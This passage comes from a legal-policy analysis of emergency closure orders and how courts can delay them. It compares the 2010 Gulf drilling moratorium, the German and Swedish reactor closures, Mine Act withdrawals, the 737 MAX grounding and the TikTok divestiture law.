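Four days later Salazar withdrew the May order and issued another, with 22 pages of reasons. It covered the same rigs until the same date, November 30. The May order had used a depth of 500 feet as a shorthand for the risks of certain equipment. The new order specified the equipment instead, and applied to wells drilled with a blowout preventer on the seabed, or with one at the surface on a floating rig. Salazar explained that a preventer on the seabed is harder to reach and repair, and that on a floating rig the high-pressure pipe to the seabed is exposed to currents and can fail from fatigue.

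He gave three grounds and said each was sufficient by itself:

- Nobody yet knew why the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer had failed. New tests had found problems with the preventers on the relief wells that BP was drilling to stop the leak, and only a few companies made such equipment for the whole industry.
- The industry could not contain a deepwater blowout. BP had been trying for more than 80 days, with help from other oil companies, and executives had admitted to Congress that many of their methods were improvised.
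- The cleanup was using most of the available ships and equipment. BP had projected in March that it could skim 491,721 barrels of oil a day, but it was averaging fewer than 900.

Salazar also answered Feldman's point about inspections. Inspectors had found no violations on 27 of the 29 rigs they checked after the accident, but the Deepwater Horizon had passed its last inspections too. As for the industry's good safety record, he noted that deepwater drilling had begun in earnest only in the late 1990s.

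He considered and rejected three alternatives. The first was to let drilling resume under the safety rules already issued. The second was to let companies that met certain criteria out of the halt early, but he said officials did not yet know enough to write the criteria. The third, proposed by the industry, was to exempt types of well that it considered lower-risk, but he thought these were still too dangerous while BP's well was leaking. He chose to end the halt on November 30 to allow time for new safety rules and because the hurricane season, which could interrupt a cleanup, ended that day.

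### Whether better reasons would have saved the May order

An agency that acts within weeks of an accident cannot know which other rigs share the fault. The failed blowout preventer was still on the seabed in July, so investigators could not examine it. Salazar could have tried to suspend only the dangerous rigs, but his main way to identify them was an inspection that the Deepwater Horizon had passed. Halting every rig with the same kind of equipment was therefore a reasonable response to not knowing the cause.

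But if not knowing the cause were always enough to justify a shutdown, an agency could close an entire industry after any accident for as long as it liked. Officials who must justify the scope of an order have to explain what the affected rigs have in common, why a narrower order would not work and when the halt should end. They can do this even in an emergency, as Salazar mostly did 45 days after his first order.

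Interior Secretary Ken Salazar could probably have provided much of the needed justification in May. In a September order in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), Judge Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana described a dispute over how new the evidence was. The government said it had relied on 618 new documents totaling more than 6,000 pages. The companies replied that these made up at most 22 percent of the record, and that documents available before May 28 had anticipated nearly every statement in the July memorandum. They wanted to show that the second order merely reissued the first. But if they were right, Interior already had most of the material for a defensible order when it issued its one-page memorandum in May. Some evidence did come later, including the executives' testimony in June and several more weeks of failure to contain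 the well.

The May order would have had a good chance of surviving an appeal if it had included the reasons given in July. *Interior hits the pause button again* (2010), a commentary on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, argued that the new order should be upheld because it answered Feldman's main concern. Feldman might not have agreed, since in September he still objected to blaming every operator for one blowout and noted that the government's latest filings remained specific to the Deepwater Horizon. A fuller explanation also would not have excused the claim about the experts.

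Feldman also faulted Salazar for not balancing safety against the policy of making offshore leases available for development. Salazar replied in July that the statute did not require any balancing before he suspended drilling, and that another spill would cost more than the halt anyway. This legal dispute might have mattered as much as the evidence, but no ruling in Hornbeck's case resolved it or decided whether the July order was valid.

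### Reissuing an order after an injunction

The government argued that the July order made the lawsuit moot, leaving nothing for a court to decide. Feldman disagreed, because a defendant usually cannot end a case by stopping conduct it is likely to repeat, and Interior had arguably repeated it already. The Fifth Circuit appeals court nevertheless dismissed the government's appeal on September 29. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), two of the three judges called the injunction "legally and practically dead" because it blocked only an order that Salazar had withdrawn.

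Judge James Dennis dissented. He thought the court had all the evidence it needed to decide whether the May order was arbitrary, and that the public was entitled to an answer. In his view, Salazar could prepare a second order during the appeal but could not put it into force if that would end the court's review of the first. This approach would have stopped the government from avoiding a ruling, but it would also have left the Gulf with no enforceable halt to drilling during the appeal unless the court granted a stay.

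Salazar lifted the suspension on October 12, seven weeks early. In the Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*, he cited new drilling rules and the industry's commitment to spend $1 billion on a containment system. BP's well had also been sealed by then, which freed up cleanup equipment. The two orders lasted 137 days in all, and the injunction blocked enforcement for 20 of them. Companies still needed new permits after October, and by February 2, 2011, Interior had not issued any for the activities the July order had barred.

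On that date Feldman held the government in civil contempt for disobeying his injunction. He conceded that issuing the second moratorium was not contempt by itself. But officials had reconsidered the matter without first asking him to send it back to the department, had repeatedly vowed to restore the moratorium, and had told operators to expect a new one. He saw "determined disregard" in this conduct as a whole, and later approved an award of about $530,000 for the companies' legal fees and costs.

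The Fifth Circuit reversed Feldman's contempt ruling by two votes to one in November 2012 and issued a revised opinion in April 2013. Judge Leslie Southwick agreed that Interior had tried to avoid the injunction's effect. But the injunction only barred officials from enforcing the May order, which they had not done. It did not require them to ask permission before writing a new order, or prohibit an identical one. Judge Jennifer Elrod, dissenting, warned that this reading could encourage parties to find creative ways around court orders. Legal Planet's *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012) had criticized her dissent from the first version of the opinion for showing too little respect for the executive branch.

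Southwick's narrow reading of the injunction follows from the reason Feldman issued it. An agency whose only mistake is a poor explanation can correct it by giving a better one, and a court that forbade this would be deciding the safety question itself. Hornbeck had also argued that the statute did not authorize a six-month halt on all drilling, but Feldman did not rule on that claim. Southwick wrote that an injunction on that basis would have made this "a very different case", since an agency cannot gain a power that Congress did not give it by explaining its decision better.

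The Supreme Court declined to hear Hornbeck's appeal in December 2013. Hornbeck had argued that appeals courts disagree about whether a judge can punish conduct that defeats an injunction's purpose without violating its words, according to SCOTUSblog's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Jewell* (2013). By Hornbeck's count, three of these courts allow it, including the one that covers Chicago, so an agency that quickly reissues a blocked order there may be taking a greater risk.

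## Reactor closures in Germany and Sweden: hearings, delay and compensation

Judge Feldman blocked the first Gulf drilling moratorium 25 days after it began. A German court took almost two years to rule on a March 2011 order that kept two reactors at Biblis, in the state of Hesse, shut for three months. By the time it found the order unlawful, parliament had closed both reactors for good, leaving only compensation in dispute. In Sweden, the delay helped the owner. The country's highest administrative court suspended an order to close the Barsebäck 1 reactor in 1998 and upheld it thirteen months later, and the reactor ran for seventeen months past its original closing date.

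### The three-month moratorium

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami set off the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Three months earlier, Germany had given its reactors an average of twelve more years to run. Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended that extension on March 14. The next day her government agreed with the states that the seven oldest reactors would stay off the grid for three months while experts reviewed the safety of every German plant. Of the seven, Brunsbüttel had already been down for repairs since 2007, according to the Bundestag (2011), and Biblis B had been in a planned overhaul since February.

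The German states supervise reactors on behalf of the federal government, which can give them instructions. On March 16 the federal environment ministry sent the states a legal basis and reasons for the closures. Two days later Hesse's environment ministry ordered the energy company RWE to shut down Biblis A immediately and keep Biblis B offline, and RWE complied the same day. The fullest account is the Hessischer Landtag's *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), the report of a state parliamentary inquiry into who was responsible for the order.

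Hesse relied on a section of the Atomic Energy Act that lets a supervisor halt a reactor because of a danger. It argued that a suspicion of danger was enough, and that a suspicion existed whenever justified uncertainty meant that damage could not be completely ruled out, a test no reactor could pass. In its order, Hesse named no defect at Biblis and argued only that older plants in general might rest on design assumptions that Fukushima had put in doubt. That was a fair reason to review the oldest plants first, but the Öko-Institut (2011), a German environmental research institute, argued at the time that the orders were probably unlawful because no ministry had shown a danger at any particular plant.

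Some of Hesse's own officials were uneasy too. Guntram Finke, who ran the ministry's nuclear department, had doubts about the suspicion of danger and told the minister, Lucia Puttrich, that he would prefer not to sign the document. Her deputy signed it instead, and nobody in Finke's department initialed it.

### A lawsuit that suspends the order

Under Germany's code of administrative procedure, filing a lawsuit against an official order normally suspends the order immediately. Unlike in an American court, the owner does not have to show that it will probably win or that it faces irreparable harm. Officials can prevent the suspension by ordering immediate enforcement, but they have to explain in writing why the public interest requires enforcement before a judgment. The owner can then ask a judge to restore the suspension.

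Hesse had not made its March order immediately enforceable, so RWE's suit on April 1 suspended the order after it had bound the company for two weeks. The ministry conceded the suspension in a letter that day, along with the fact that running Biblis A was now legally possible.

The same letter told RWE to warn the ministry before heating the reactor's primary circuit, the loop of water that carries heat away from the core. If RWE decided to restart the reactor, the ministry intended to order immediate enforcement. The federal ministry had already supplied the justification that an accident was unlikely, but the possible damage was so extreme that the public interest required removing the risk during the review. A federal official had advised Hesse to wait until RWE prepared to restart, because the federal environment minister, Norbert Röttgen, wanted the company to take a position first.

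### Why RWE did not restart

Biblis A never ran again. On May 11 Finke's department noted that RWE could start the reactor at any time without the ministry's consent but was taking no steps to do so.

RWE had announced on the morning of April 1 that it was not preparing a restart, then withdrew the statement within hours. It now said that the question of a restart would not arise if the authorities ordered immediate enforcement, and that otherwise it would have to assume they saw no danger. Spiegel Online, in an article that the Hessischer Landtag reprints, suggested that RWE feared its shareholders might sue the board for giving up an estimated €1 million of profit a day without a binding order to justify it. On this reading, RWE wanted Hesse to order immediate enforcement, but Hesse was reluctant because it would be liable if a court later struck the order down.

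Jürgen Großmann, then RWE's chief executive, told the inquiry that he could not comment on why Biblis A had stayed off. He described heated public opinion and attempts to get onto the site, and said that not everything possible can be carried through. The threat of immediate enforcement was probably enough to keep the reactor off, just as Salazar's promise of a second moratorium had idled the Gulf rigs.

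The three months ended on June 18, before the new phase-out law was in force, and RWE again had the right to run its reactors. Großmann had written to Hesse's premier, Volker Bouffier, asking for a formal decision on Biblis B. Bouffier replied on June 13 that he expected RWE not to use its right to restart, "with a view to trusting cooperation" in the future, and that the nuclear regulator would otherwise take action. Großmann said this letter gave him legal certainty, while Bouffier and his staff called it purely political. Bouffier had said that Röttgen's ministry backed the threat, but Röttgen testified that if a company has a right to do something, the authorities cannot act against it.

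RWE announced on June 16 that Biblis B would stay shut down. For about eleven weeks after the suit, no enforceable order prevented RWE from running Biblis A, but the state still got the closure it wanted.

### The hearing that Hesse skipped

German officials must normally hear a company before issuing an order against it. They can skip the hearing if the danger is too urgent, much as American law often lets the hearing follow an emergency order. Hesse gave a different reason, writing that a formal hearing was not called for because RWE already knew the order's main contents and had commented on them in the media.

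On February 27, 2013, Hesse's Higher Administrative Court ruled that the state's order to close Biblis had been unlawful on two grounds, each sufficient on its own. First, Hesse had not properly heard RWE. Second, the conditions for using the Atomic Energy Act had not been met, Hesse had not properly exercised its discretion, and the measure was disproportionate. The court could still rule on the expired order because RWE seriously intended to sue for damages. It left damages to the civil courts, as World Nuclear News' *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful* reports.

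Hesse tried to appeal, but the Federal Administrative Court refused on December 20, 2013. It reasoned that the missing hearing was enough to support the ruling, so it did not consider the other ground. No further appeal was possible, according to World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*. Only Hesse's court has therefore ruled on whether officials may close a plant because of an accident at a different one.

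Hesse could have tried to repair the mistake by hearing RWE during the lawsuit, but its officials discussed this and decided against it. They were confident the order would stand, and they thought a late hearing would be honest only if the ministry was prepared to change its mind. The state's lawyer, Siegfried de Witt, told the inquiry that he did not expect the federal ministry to change the decision. The officials deserve some credit for not holding a hearing for show, but their explanation also supports the court's point, because RWE had faced a decision that nobody in Hesse felt free to reconsider.

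Finke argued that a hearing would not have affected the compensation, because the order would have failed on its substance anyway. He may be right about the lawsuit, but a real hearing in March might still have forced the ministry to say what it thought was wrong with Biblis or admit that it had no specific concern.

The federal government and Hesse never agreed during the inquiry on who had made the decision. Puttrich testified that the federal government had dictated the order and that Hesse had no choice. Röttgen testified that each state was free to refuse and that he had never issued an instruction. Entergy and Enbridge argued that a state had intruded on federal authority, whereas Hesse said it had acted at Biblis on the federal government's behalf. RWE sued both governments for about €235 million on August 25, 2014.

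### The companies that did not sue in time

RWE was the only utility to challenge the moratorium while it was in force, according to Power Magazine. E.ON shut its Isar 1 and Unterweser reactors and waited until 2014 to sue for €382 million. DW's *Court rules against Eon's damage claim* (2016) reports that a regional court in Hanover rejected the claim in July 2016 because E.ON could have challenged the closures immediately but did not.

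The ruling follows from a rule in the German Civil Code. Someone who deliberately or carelessly fails to use a legal remedy that would have prevented a loss cannot later claim that loss from the state. A company that fails to challenge an unlawful order in this way therefore cannot recover losses that a challenge would have prevented.

E.ON answered that a lawsuit would have lasted longer than the three-month moratorium, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *E.ON fail to win compensation for German plant closures*. This is a weak legal argument, because simply filing a suit would have suspended the order until officials took a further step. But E.ON's prediction was good, since RWE did file and its reactor still produced no electricity.

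EnBW, another utility, had lost a similar case in Bonn in April 2016. It had sought €261 million from the federal government and the state of Baden-Württemberg over Neckarwestheim I and Philippsburg I (Lang and Lang 2016, *EnBW*). A press release from April 2011 hurt its case because, according to DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case*, EnBW had publicly doubted that the moratorium was legal but said it would not go to court.

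The same rule could have weakened RWE's case. Its suit had freed it to run Biblis A from April 1, so the governments could argue that any later loss came from its own decision not to restart the reactor. At Spiegel Online's figure of €1 million a day, RWE lost about €14 million in the two weeks before the suit and about €77 million in the 77 days between the suit and the reactor's next planned overhaul. RWE could reply that the right to restart was worth nothing because the ministry had promised to block a restart.

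The claim for Biblis B was even harder to make. Its overhaul was due to run until May 22, and RWE had extended the work to fit the moratorium. A faulty pump seal and unfinished building work then caused further delays, and the ministry did not declare the overhaul complete until January 2012.

No court settled these points. In November 2016, E.ON was appealing its defeat, according to Clean Energy Wire's *E.ON continues to seek compensation for temporary shutdown of nuclear power plants* (2016). The next month, the utilities agreed to drop their claims over the moratorium as part of a larger deal with the government on paying for nuclear waste.

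### What the permanent phase-out cost

The law that replaced the moratorium took effect on August 6, 2011. It permanently closed the seven reactors and an eighth, Krümmel, and set deadlines for closing the other nine, the last at the end of 2022. RWE estimated that the phase-out cost it more than €1 billion in 2011 alone, according to World Nuclear News.

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that parliament's nuclear phase-out law violated their property rights. On December 6, 2016, the Court upheld most of the law. It held that parliament had not expropriated the companies, because the state had limited how they could use their reactors but had not acquired anything. It also held that parliament could respond to Fukushima without new evidence that German reactors were dangerous. Because parliament was making policy,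 it did not have to prove the conditions in an existing statute, as a ministry had to when it ordered Biblis closed for three months. Parliament could therefore close the plant permanently over much the same general worry that had not justified the ministry's order.

The Court did find that the companies were entitled to some money. A 2002 phase-out law had allotted each reactor a fixed amount of electricity to produce before it closed, and RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use all of their allotments. Operators had also invested in their plants between late 2010 and March 2011, relying on the extension that parliament then withdrew. The Court required compensation for the unusable allotments and for these investments, but not for the loss of the twelve extra years. It awarded no sum and gave the government until June 30, 2018 to fix the problem, as German Economy Online (2016) reports.

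Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018. Vattenfall challenged that too, and in 2020 the Court held that the new law was inadequate and had never properly come into force.

Vattenfall also had a remedy that the German companies lacked. In 2012 it took Germany to arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, and claimed €4.7 billion plus interest for Krümmel and Brunsbüttel. A tribunal of the World Bank's arbitration center in Washington had the case for almost nine years but never ruled on whether Germany owed anything. The reactors stayed shut throughout.

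In March 2021 the German government agreed to pay the four utilities about €2.43 billion in return for ending all their remaining cases, including the arbitration. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. Vattenfall received the most, even though its two reactors had been mostly idle since 2007, because the payments mainly covered electricity that a company could no longer produce under its 2002 allotment.

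Compensation had little to do with whether a government had broken the law. E.ON and EnBW won nothing in court for three months of closure, though Hesse's court had found a similar order unlawful. Every operator received some compensation for the phase-out, which the Constitutional Court had mostly upheld.

### Barsebäck 1

The Barsebäck nuclear plant stood on Sweden's southwestern coast, about 20 kilometers from Copenhagen, and Danish governments had long wanted it closed. A 1997 Swedish law let the government end a reactor's right to operate as part of a change in energy policy, and entitled the owner to compensation. The government first used the law on February 5, 1998, when it ordered Barsebäck 1 to close by the end of June.

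The owner, Sydkraft, asked the Supreme Administrative Court to review the decision. It complained, among other things, that the government was closing a private company's reactor while the state's own company, Vattenfall, kept all its reactors and competed with Sydkraft for customers. On May 14, about six weeks before the deadline, the Court suspended the order. On June 16, 1999, it ruled that the order was lawful. Barsebäck 1 shut down on November 30, 1999.

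An American judge might well have found no irreparable harm and refused Sydkraft's request, since the Swedish statute promised payment. But by the government's own reasoning, the suspension did the public little harm. Sweden did not claim that the reactor was about to fail. It had let Barsebäck 1 run since 1975 and let its twin, Barsebäck 2, run until 2005. If the Court had allowed the closure and later ruled for Sydkraft, the company would have had to bring back operators who had found other jobs. The Court's actual ruling left more than five months for an orderly shutdown.

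Sydkraft took most of its compensation as a share in another nuclear plant. Under an agreement with the state and Vattenfall, it received about a quarter of a joint company that owned both Barsebäck and Vattenfall's Ringhals plant. The state then paid Vattenfall nearly 6 billion kronor for the share it gave up. The agreement spared Sydkraft a long lawsuit over the value of a closed reactor, but it was possible only because the state owned a similar business that it could share.

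### Who pays for a mistaken closure

If a government has to pay for unlawful closures, its officials have a reason to check the evidence and hear the owner before they act. Hesse would have benefited from that incentive in March 2011. But liability can also discourage orders that officials ought to make. In the chlorine plant example, 90 days of closure cost the owner $36 million and avoid a 9 percent chance of a release. Suppose that a release would do $1 billion of damage and that a court is one-third likely to find the order unlawful. The closure avoids about $86 million of expected harm, which is more than it costs. The agency, however, would face an expected bill of $12 million for ordering it, while the town would bear the damage from a release if the agency did nothing.

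There are signs of this caution at Biblis. Spiegel Online blamed fear of liability for Hesse's refusal to order immediate enforcement. The inquiry also examined a political promise by the federal government to bear the liability if the utilities sued. Such a promise can make a state more willing to act, but it also gives the state less reason to check whether the order is sound.

Sweden avoided part of the problem by separating payment from fault. Its government owed Sydkraft compensation even though the closure was lawful, so officials could budget for the payment and had nothing to gain by denying a mistake. This rule suits a planned closure where the owner has done nothing wrong, but it would be a poor rule for a company that had let its plant become dangerous, because the public would be paying the owner to stop endangering them.

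American law is much less generous to owners. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, but a closure usually leaves the owner in possession, and courts do not readily treat it as a taking. In 1887 the Supreme Court let Kansas shut its breweries without compensating their owners, and in 1958 it refused compensation to the owners of gold mines that the federal government had closed during the Second World War to free up workers and equipment. Since *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), courts have generally weighed the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. A short closure for safety is unlikely to count as a taking under that test. Owners also cannot easily get damages for an official's bad judgment, because federal law shields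 the government from most claims over discretionary decisions. An American owner that cannot expect to be paid later therefore has more reason to seek an injunction or a stay at the start.

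## Mines, aircraft and TikTok: laws that limit what a court can delay

A legislature can make it harder for an owner to get a closure order suspended during a lawsuit, or forbid judges to suspend it. At Biblis, RWE's lawsuit automatically suspended Hesse's order. In the United States, when a federal inspector orders a mine cleared because of an imminent danger, no court may suspend the order before ruling on its validity. Congress set milder limits on delay in the laws on surface mining and aviation, and in the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market.

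### Withdrawal orders in mines

The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, known as the Mine Act, lets an inspector act alone. An inspector who finds an imminent danger decides how much of the mine it affects and orders the operator to remove everyone from that area except a few people, such as those needed to fix the problem. A danger is imminent if it could reasonably cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can correct it. The order must be in writing and describe the dangerous conditions in detail. It lasts until an inspector finds that the danger and its causes are gone, or until someone with the power to review the order overturns it, under the U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining*.

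The operator has 30 days to contest the order before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC), an independent body that decides disputes between mine operators and the Labor Department. The Commission must offer a hearing "forthwith". Until it rules, the operator can reopen the area only by satisfying an inspector that the danger is gone, because the statute bars both the Commission and the courts from granting temporary relief from an imminent-danger order. An appeals court can grant such relief in some other mine-safety cases, according to *30 U.S.C. § 816 Judicial Review of Commission Orders*.

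For slower dangers, the Mine Act follows the usual sequence of offering a hearing before issuing an order. If an inspector finds conditions that existing technology cannot fix and that could become an imminent danger but are not one yet, the inspector issues only a notice. The Secretary of Labor then investigates and offers a public hearing, and can order people out only after that. Operators therefore lose the prior hearing only when an inspector decides there is no time for one.

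That makes the word "imminent" very important, and the Commission has read it strictly. In *Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company* (1991), FMSHRC threw out a withdrawal order because a serious hazard that may cause harm in the future is not enough. In *Wyoming Fuel Company v. Secretary of Labor* (1991), methane had risen above 1.5 percent in the air leaving the mine workings. Another rule already required the operator to withdraw miners and cut the power at that level, but the Commission held that the reading did not by itself prove an imminent danger. Both cases had 1990 docket numbers, so the operators had probably waited about a year for a ruling. Unless their mines were still shut, the rulings would have helped these two operators less than later ones.

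An operator can physically keep working despite the inspector's order, but it breaks the law as soon as it does. The Secretary can then seek penalties and ask a federal district court for an injunction. Enbridge, by contrast, could treat Michigan's notice as one side's opinion about a contract until a judge ruled otherwise.

### Why closing first satisfied due process

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take someone's property "without due process of law", which ordinarily requires a hearing beforehand. The leading case on when officials can close a business before holding a hearing is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981).

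The case concerned the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977. The Secretary of the Interior must order all or part of the work at a surface coal mine to stop at once if a federal inspection shows that the mine is violating the Act and creating an immediate danger to the public or a significant and imminent environmental harm. Congress had in mind disasters such as the 1972 flood at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, which killed 124 people and left 4,000 homeless after a dam made of mine waste collapsed.

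This law is easier on operators than the Mine Act. A mine operator can immediately ask the Secretary for temporary relief, and the Secretary must answer within five days. If the Secretary refuses, the operator can go to court. The order also expires after 30 days unless the government holds a public hearing at or near the mine.

Trial judges disagreed about these orders. An association of Virginia coal producers and 63 of its members sued in October 1978 to have much of the Act struck down. An early ruling in that case held that inspectors denied due process when they stopped a mine for 30 days without prior notice or a hearing, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary. A federal court in Tennessee upheld the same power in June 1980, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia v. Andrus* (1980). By then the Virginia judge had held a 13-day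 trial and barred the Secretary from issuing immediate orders until Congress wrote more objective criteria. He was struck by one company's significant losses under three orders that reviewers later overturned. He also thought five days was too long to wait for an answer and substituted 24 hours.

The Supreme Court reversed him on all of this. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that a hearing ordinarily comes first, but he applied an old exception for emergencies. Since 1908 the Court had allowed officials to seize food they believed to be rotten before the owner could contest the seizure. Marshall reasoned that protecting public health and safety is among a government's strongest interests, and that waiting for a hearing could defeat that purpose in the situations these orders addressed.

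Marshall then considered whether the Act did enough to prevent mistakes. The main safeguard was its definition of danger, which required an inspector to ask whether a rational person facing the same conditions would refuse to stay exposed for as long as the repair would take. Marshall thought this was more specific than the standards in other emergency statutes the Court had upheld, one of which applied to officials "unfit" to manage a savings bank. The other safeguard was prompt review, and he thought the three overturned orders showed that the review procedure worked. As for the 24-hour limit, nobody had shown that the Secretary actually took five days, that the wait had hurt any particular operator, or that a faster answer was feasible.

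The reasoning about the overturned orders is only partly convincing, because review corrected the mistakes but nobody had to repay the company's losses. Marshall answered that due process requires a sound procedure, not a correct result every time. He added in a footnote that a pattern of abuse and arbitrary orders might lead to a different result, though three reversals were far too few to prove such a pattern.

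*Hodel* also has limits that would matter for other kinds of closure. The coal companies had challenged the statute as a whole, so the Court did not rule on whether any particular order was fair. The statute gave operators a chance of relief within days, and the Court did not decide whether Congress can refuse all temporary relief, as it did in the Mine Act. Marshall also quoted an earlier case holding that a later hearing is enough "where only property rights are concerned", so a company that publishes or carries speech can argue that more than property is at stake.

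Judges could still block particular orders under the surface-mining law after the ruling. By 1984, a federal district court had issued preliminary injunctions barring cessation orders at certain mines in Virginia, and the Secretary's appeal was before Judge K.K. Hall of the Fourth Circuit.

### The grounding of the 737 MAX

The FAA can issue an order immediately when it finds an emergency affecting air safety. It did so on March 13, 2019, three days after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. A Lion Air MAX had crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189.

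The day before the order, the FAA had said it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft. It changed position after receiving evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite data, suggesting that the two flights might have failed in the same way. Perez notes that the FAA was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to act, after China on March 11 and the European regulator on March 12. The order let aircraft already in the air finish their flights and then kept the whole model out of service.

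In the Gulf drilling case, Judge Feldman asked whether all airplanes were a danger because one was. The FAA had a better answer than the Interior Department gave in May 2010. It grounded one model with a shared design and cited similarities between two crashes of that model. The FAA did not yet know the cause, but it could explain why the risk extended to other planes of that model and not to other aircraft.

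An airline or manufacturer can challenge such an order by petitioning a federal appeals court within 60 days. The petition does not suspend the order, but the court can suspend it for good cause after notifying the FAA. The court must accept the agency's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. No legal challenge from Boeing or U.S. airlines played a part in the MAX grounding. Boeing had publicly recommended it, and an airline that sued for permission to fly the plane would have had trouble selling tickets.

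Congress gives individual certificate holders a quicker way to challenge an order. If the FAA suspends or revokes a pilot's or airline's certificate and declares an emergency, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists. The Board must answer within five days, and if it disagrees with the FAA, the order is on hold for the rest of the appeal. The Board then has 60 days to decide the case. This process did not apply to the MAX order because that order prohibited flights by a type of aircraft and did not take away anyone's certificate.

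Investigators traced both MAX crashes to software that pushed the plane's nose down when a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On November 18, 2020, twenty months after the grounding, the FAA lifted its prohibition and published a list of corrections each aircraft needed before flying again, including new flight-control software, wiring changes, a sensor test and a test flight. Pilots also had to complete new training.

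Perez compares this with the grounding of the Boeing 787 in 2013 after two battery incidents. Neither order set a date for the fleet's return, and neither made it wait for the accident investigation to finish. Airlines could resume flying once they had made the approved repair. An owner under this kind of order knows that fixing the problem will eventually lift the restriction, though nobody can say when. In both cases the FAA worked out the conditions after the grounding, because the emergency statute contains none.

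The wait between the two MAX crashes is the strongest argument for such a power. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later. The law already allowed the FAA to act immediately, but its officials had to be willing to use that power.

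### TikTok: one court and a fixed date

Congress took a different approach to TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, by restricting the companies that distribute and host it rather than ordering TikTok itself to shut down. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed on April 24, 2024, prohibited app stores and hosting companies from distributing or supporting the app in the United States after 270 days unless ByteDance sold it. The penalty was up to $5,000 per user, or a theoretical maximum of $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users.

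Earlier attempts at a ban had failed in trial courts. In 2020 federal judges in California, Pennsylvania and Washington, D.C., blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok and the Chinese messaging app WeChat. In November 2023 a federal judge blocked Montana's TikTok ban before it took effect, partly because he thought it intruded on federal authority over foreign affairs.

The 2024 Act let challengers sue only in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., and required them to challenge the Act within 165 days of its signing. Sending every case to one appeals court kept challengers from seeking out a sympathetic trial judge, removed a round of appeals, and prevented different courts from issuing contradictory orders. But Congress neither barred the court from suspending the law nor set a deadline for its decision.

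TikTok and ByteDance sued on May 7, 2024. They and the government jointly asked for a ruling by December 6 so the Supreme Court would have time to consider the case, and the appeals court ruled that day. A week later, the appeals court refused to block the law while TikTok appealed. The Supreme Court took the case on December 18, heard it on January 10, 2025, and ruled on January 17, two days before the law was to take effect. President-elect Trump had asked the Court to postpone the deadline so he could negotiate a solution, but it did not.

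The whole case took a little over eight months, which the nine-month waiting period made possible. Vermont Yankee's distant closing date had likewise made an early trial possible. A legislature can allow such a period only if it is willing to tolerate the danger for that long.

The companies argued that the Act violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts review such laws more or less strictly depending on how they affect speech. Under strict scrutiny, which usually applies when a law targets speech for its content, the government must show a compelling reason and use the least restrictive means of achieving its aim. Under intermediate scrutiny, a content-neutral law must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

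The appeals court assumed that strict scrutiny applied and upheld the Act anyway. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the Act burdened speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. The government had defended the Act by citing fears that China would collect Americans' personal data and secretly manipulate what they saw. Because the fear of manipulation concerns the content of speech, the Court relied on the fear of data collection. It deferred to the government's prediction about what China might do, without requiring proof that China had already misused TikTok's data. No justice dissented, though Justice Gorsuch doubted that the Act was content-neutral and Justice Sotomayor thought the Court should have held, rather than assumed, that it burdened speech.

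That deference helps any government that wants to act before harm occurs. But the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and depended on a foreign adversary's control over a platform with a huge amount of personal data. Judges would not necessarily be as deferential if the government closed an American company's service because of content the service might produce.

### A law that survived review but went unenforced

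TikTok stopped working in the United States late on January 18, 2025, and came back the next day after Trump promised not to enforce the law. On January 20, his first day in office, he ordered the attorney general to take no action for 75 days. The Act allowed one extension of up to 90 days, but only if the president certified that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place. Trump did not certify this. Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until February 13. By then they had written assurances from the Justice Department that they would not face liability.

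President Trump renewed the pause on enforcement four times. In September 2025 he approved a plan to transfer TikTok's American business to a joint venture. The deal closed in January 2026, and ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 percent. TikTok therefore ran for about a year after the law's deadline, except for the hours when its owner turned it off. Although ByteDance lost in every court, the users who relied on the app were better off than if the company had won a short stay.

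Nobody had a good way to make the president enforce the Act. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) courts have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Congress had not limited how long the president could delay the closure, as it had for judges. A legislature that worries about this could let states or private parties enforce the law too, though that would mean giving up central control over when a closure happens.

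### The features side by side

These laws protect closures from delay in several ways, but no single law uses all of them. The last two rows of the table apply the same questions to AI.

| Law | When the closure takes effect | How the owner challenges it | Whether a court can suspend it first | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Act, imminent danger | At once | Review commission, within 30 days | No | An inspector finds the danger gone |
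| Surface-mining law | At once | Request to the Secretary, answer within 5 days | Yes, after the Secretary refuses | Correction, or 30 days without a public hearing |
| FAA emergency order | At once | Appeals court, within 60 days | Yes, for good cause | Corrections that the FAA specifies later |
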